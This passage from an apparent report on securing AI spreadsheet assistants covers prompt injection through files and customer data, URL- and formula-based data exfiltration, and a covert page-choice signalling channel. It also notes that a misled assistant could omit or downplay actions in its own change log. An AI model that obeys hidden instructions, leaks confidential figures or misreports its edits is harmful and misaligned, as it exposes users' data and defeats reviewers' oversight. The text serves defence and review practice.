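It also leaves some routes open. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically turn off connections to other apps, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. It also doesn't limit network access in Codex, the OpenAI agent that did best at building financial workbooks. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention formulas. If a misled assistant put a web formula into a workbook and the user downloaded it, Excel would make any request from the user's computer, where OpenAI's network controls don't apply. Excel's warnings might still stop the request.

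Ordinary ChatGPT conversations have a narrower protection against leaks through web addresses. An attacker can try to make an assistant visit an address that contains private data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's account, explains that OpenAI's web crawler keeps a list of addresses it has found. ChatGPT can open those, along with any address the user typed. An address that contains a company's unpublished revenue would not normally be on the list, so ChatGPT treats it as unsafe.

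This check doesn't require anyone to recognise secret data, but an attacker who controls many known pages could still use the choice of page to signal a little information at a time. Embrace The Red suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address within a session, which would make this slower and less reliable. The check also protects only products whose developers have included it. Spânu and Shadwell, writing for OpenAI, call it one step towards safe agents.

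Neither measure protects the figures themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that even in Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could cause an incorrect answer. For example, ChatGPT might use last year's prices in a forecast, and a person would have to notice the error.

### Can ordinary work follow the vendors' advice?

On its help page, Anthropic advises people to use Claude in Excel only with trusted spreadsheets, but it also suggests requests such as "Map the imported CSV data to my standard format" and "Tag customer feedback by sentiment and topic". Anthropic also suggests copying line items from a PDF invoice. A user could do these things with trusted material, but customer feedback almost always comes from strangers.

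People could follow the advice more closely by splitting the work. An employee could paste the feedback into a new workbook that contains nothing confidential, have an assistant with no web access or connections sort it, and copy only the counts into the company's report. A planted instruction might still distort the counts, but the workbook would contain no accounts to steal. Splitting the work adds a few minutes to each job, and someone in a hurry will probably skip it. It also doesn't work when the task is to compare an outsider's data with confidential figures, as in the attacks on Claude and Ramp.

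Microsoft's guidance for its cell function was easier to follow because Excel already offered alternatives. Microsoft advised against using the function for calculations, looking up values in the workbook, financial reporting or legal documents. Users could add a column with SUM and find a price with XLOOKUP, which both give the same answer every time. The AI function could give a different answer when it recalculated, so a figure might change after someone had checked it.

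The software enforced one of these limits by refusing to calculate in workbooks labelled Confidential or Highly Confidential. That protected a payroll file only if someone had labelled it. The other limits depended on the user. ICAEW's *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function* noted that numerical calculations were conspicuously missing from the recommended uses, and told readers to always check their results. If the function sorts 2,000 comments, checking every result means reading them all, which is the work the user wanted to avoid. Checking a random sample of 100 would give a fair idea of the error rate but would miss most of the individual mistakes.

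Anthropic's advice on accidental errors has a similar drawback. The early 2026 help page recommends having a person review work before it goes to a client and verifying any calculation that matters for an audit. Anthropic also tells users to review all changes before finalising their work. That is reasonable for a task that changes ten cells, but the financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* required changes to well over a thousand.

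### Modelling standards

Modelling standards can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. ICAEW's financial modelling code, for example, encourages people to separate inputs from calculations, break long calculations into simple steps and use consistent formulas. If a row in a ten-year monthly forecast uses the same formula throughout, a reviewer can read one cell and let software confirm that the other 119 match it. If an assistant has written a slightly different formula for each year, the reviewer has to understand ten formulas.

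The evidence that such standards help is mostly indirect. The software maps that helped Powell and colleagues' auditors find mistakes work only if a workbook's formulas follow a pattern. Keeping inputs in their own cells also makes them easier to compare with a contract or price list. But a row can follow the standard and still be wrong, for example if the same formula pays staff their full monthly salary twice a month in all 120 months.

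For people, the main drawback of following a spreadsheet standard is the time it takes to plan and tidy a workbook. An assistant can do some of this work in minutes, so a standard may take less time to follow. But the low pass rates in MBABench-2.0, where every agent received a written house style, suggest that an assistant may not follow the standard it is given. The AI judge in that test was much better at finding departures from a precise list of criteria, so it makes sense to run a separate AI checker after the workbook is finished.

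### Change logs

A change log helps a reviewer find what the assistant did. Claude in Excel highlights the cells it changes, adds explanations and warns before overwriting existing data. It can also record its actions in an optional log tab. Someone whose forecast had changed overnight could use the log to find the edited growth rate without comparing every cell with yesterday's copy.

But the assistant writes this log inside the workbook it is editing, so the log is poor evidence if an attacker has misled the assistant, which might then leave out an action or describe it as harmless. Excel's own version history is a better record because the assistant doesn't write it. When the help page was written, Claude in Excel didn't save chats between sessions, and its activity didn't appear in the audit logs that Anthropic provides to large organisations.

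A reviewer also can't tell from a log whether a change was right. An entry such as "updated the interest rate from 4 percent to 6 percent" is accurate whether the new rate came from the bank, a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction. Keeping the log takes almost no effort, but reading it takes time, and a reviewer can miss the one important entry in a long list of routine formatting changes.

### Separate recalculation

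Recalculating a result separately can catch errors that a log can't, provided the person checking starts from the original documents. Suppose a company borrows $200,000 for 25 years at 4 percent. The monthly payment should be $1,055.67, but if an assistant has changed the rate to 6 percent, the workbook will show $1,288.60. A person who copies the rate from the workbook into a calculator will also get $1,288.60 and miss the error, which they would have found by using the rate in the loan agreement.

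The same applies to a second AI assistant. If it receives only the finished workbook, it may find a broken formula but cannot tell that the rate is wrong. If it also receives the hidden instruction, the instruction may mislead it too. The second calculation is much more independent if the assistant receives the original request and the source documents but not the first assistant's workbook, though both assistants could still misread the request.

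Rebuilding everything by hand can take as long as the original work, which would cancel most of the time an assistant saved. A quicker check covers the important totals and a few detailed rows. For example, an accountant could compare total sales with the ledger, recalculate one month by hand and change one input to see whether the results respond. This would show if an attacker had halved all the figures, but could miss a single false invoice offset by another.

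### Review by someone else

Review has stronger evidence behind it than the other defences against honest error. At the detection rates in the experiments Panko describes, one reviewer would miss about four out of ten errors of similar difficulty in an assistant's workbook. A team of three would miss about two, but would use roughly three times as many person-hours.

These experiments used spreadsheets made by people. An assistant's errors may be harder to find, since many come from misreading the instructions, and reviewers often miss such errors. Reviewers should therefore read the original request before they open the workbook. Seeing the assistant's explanation first could lead them to accept its plan and check only the arithmetic.

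Companies can save money by assigning reviewers according to a workbook's importance, such as three for a tax calculation and none for a holiday rota. Someone must first decide which workbooks are important, and Powell and colleagues found no sign that companies took more care with the important ones.
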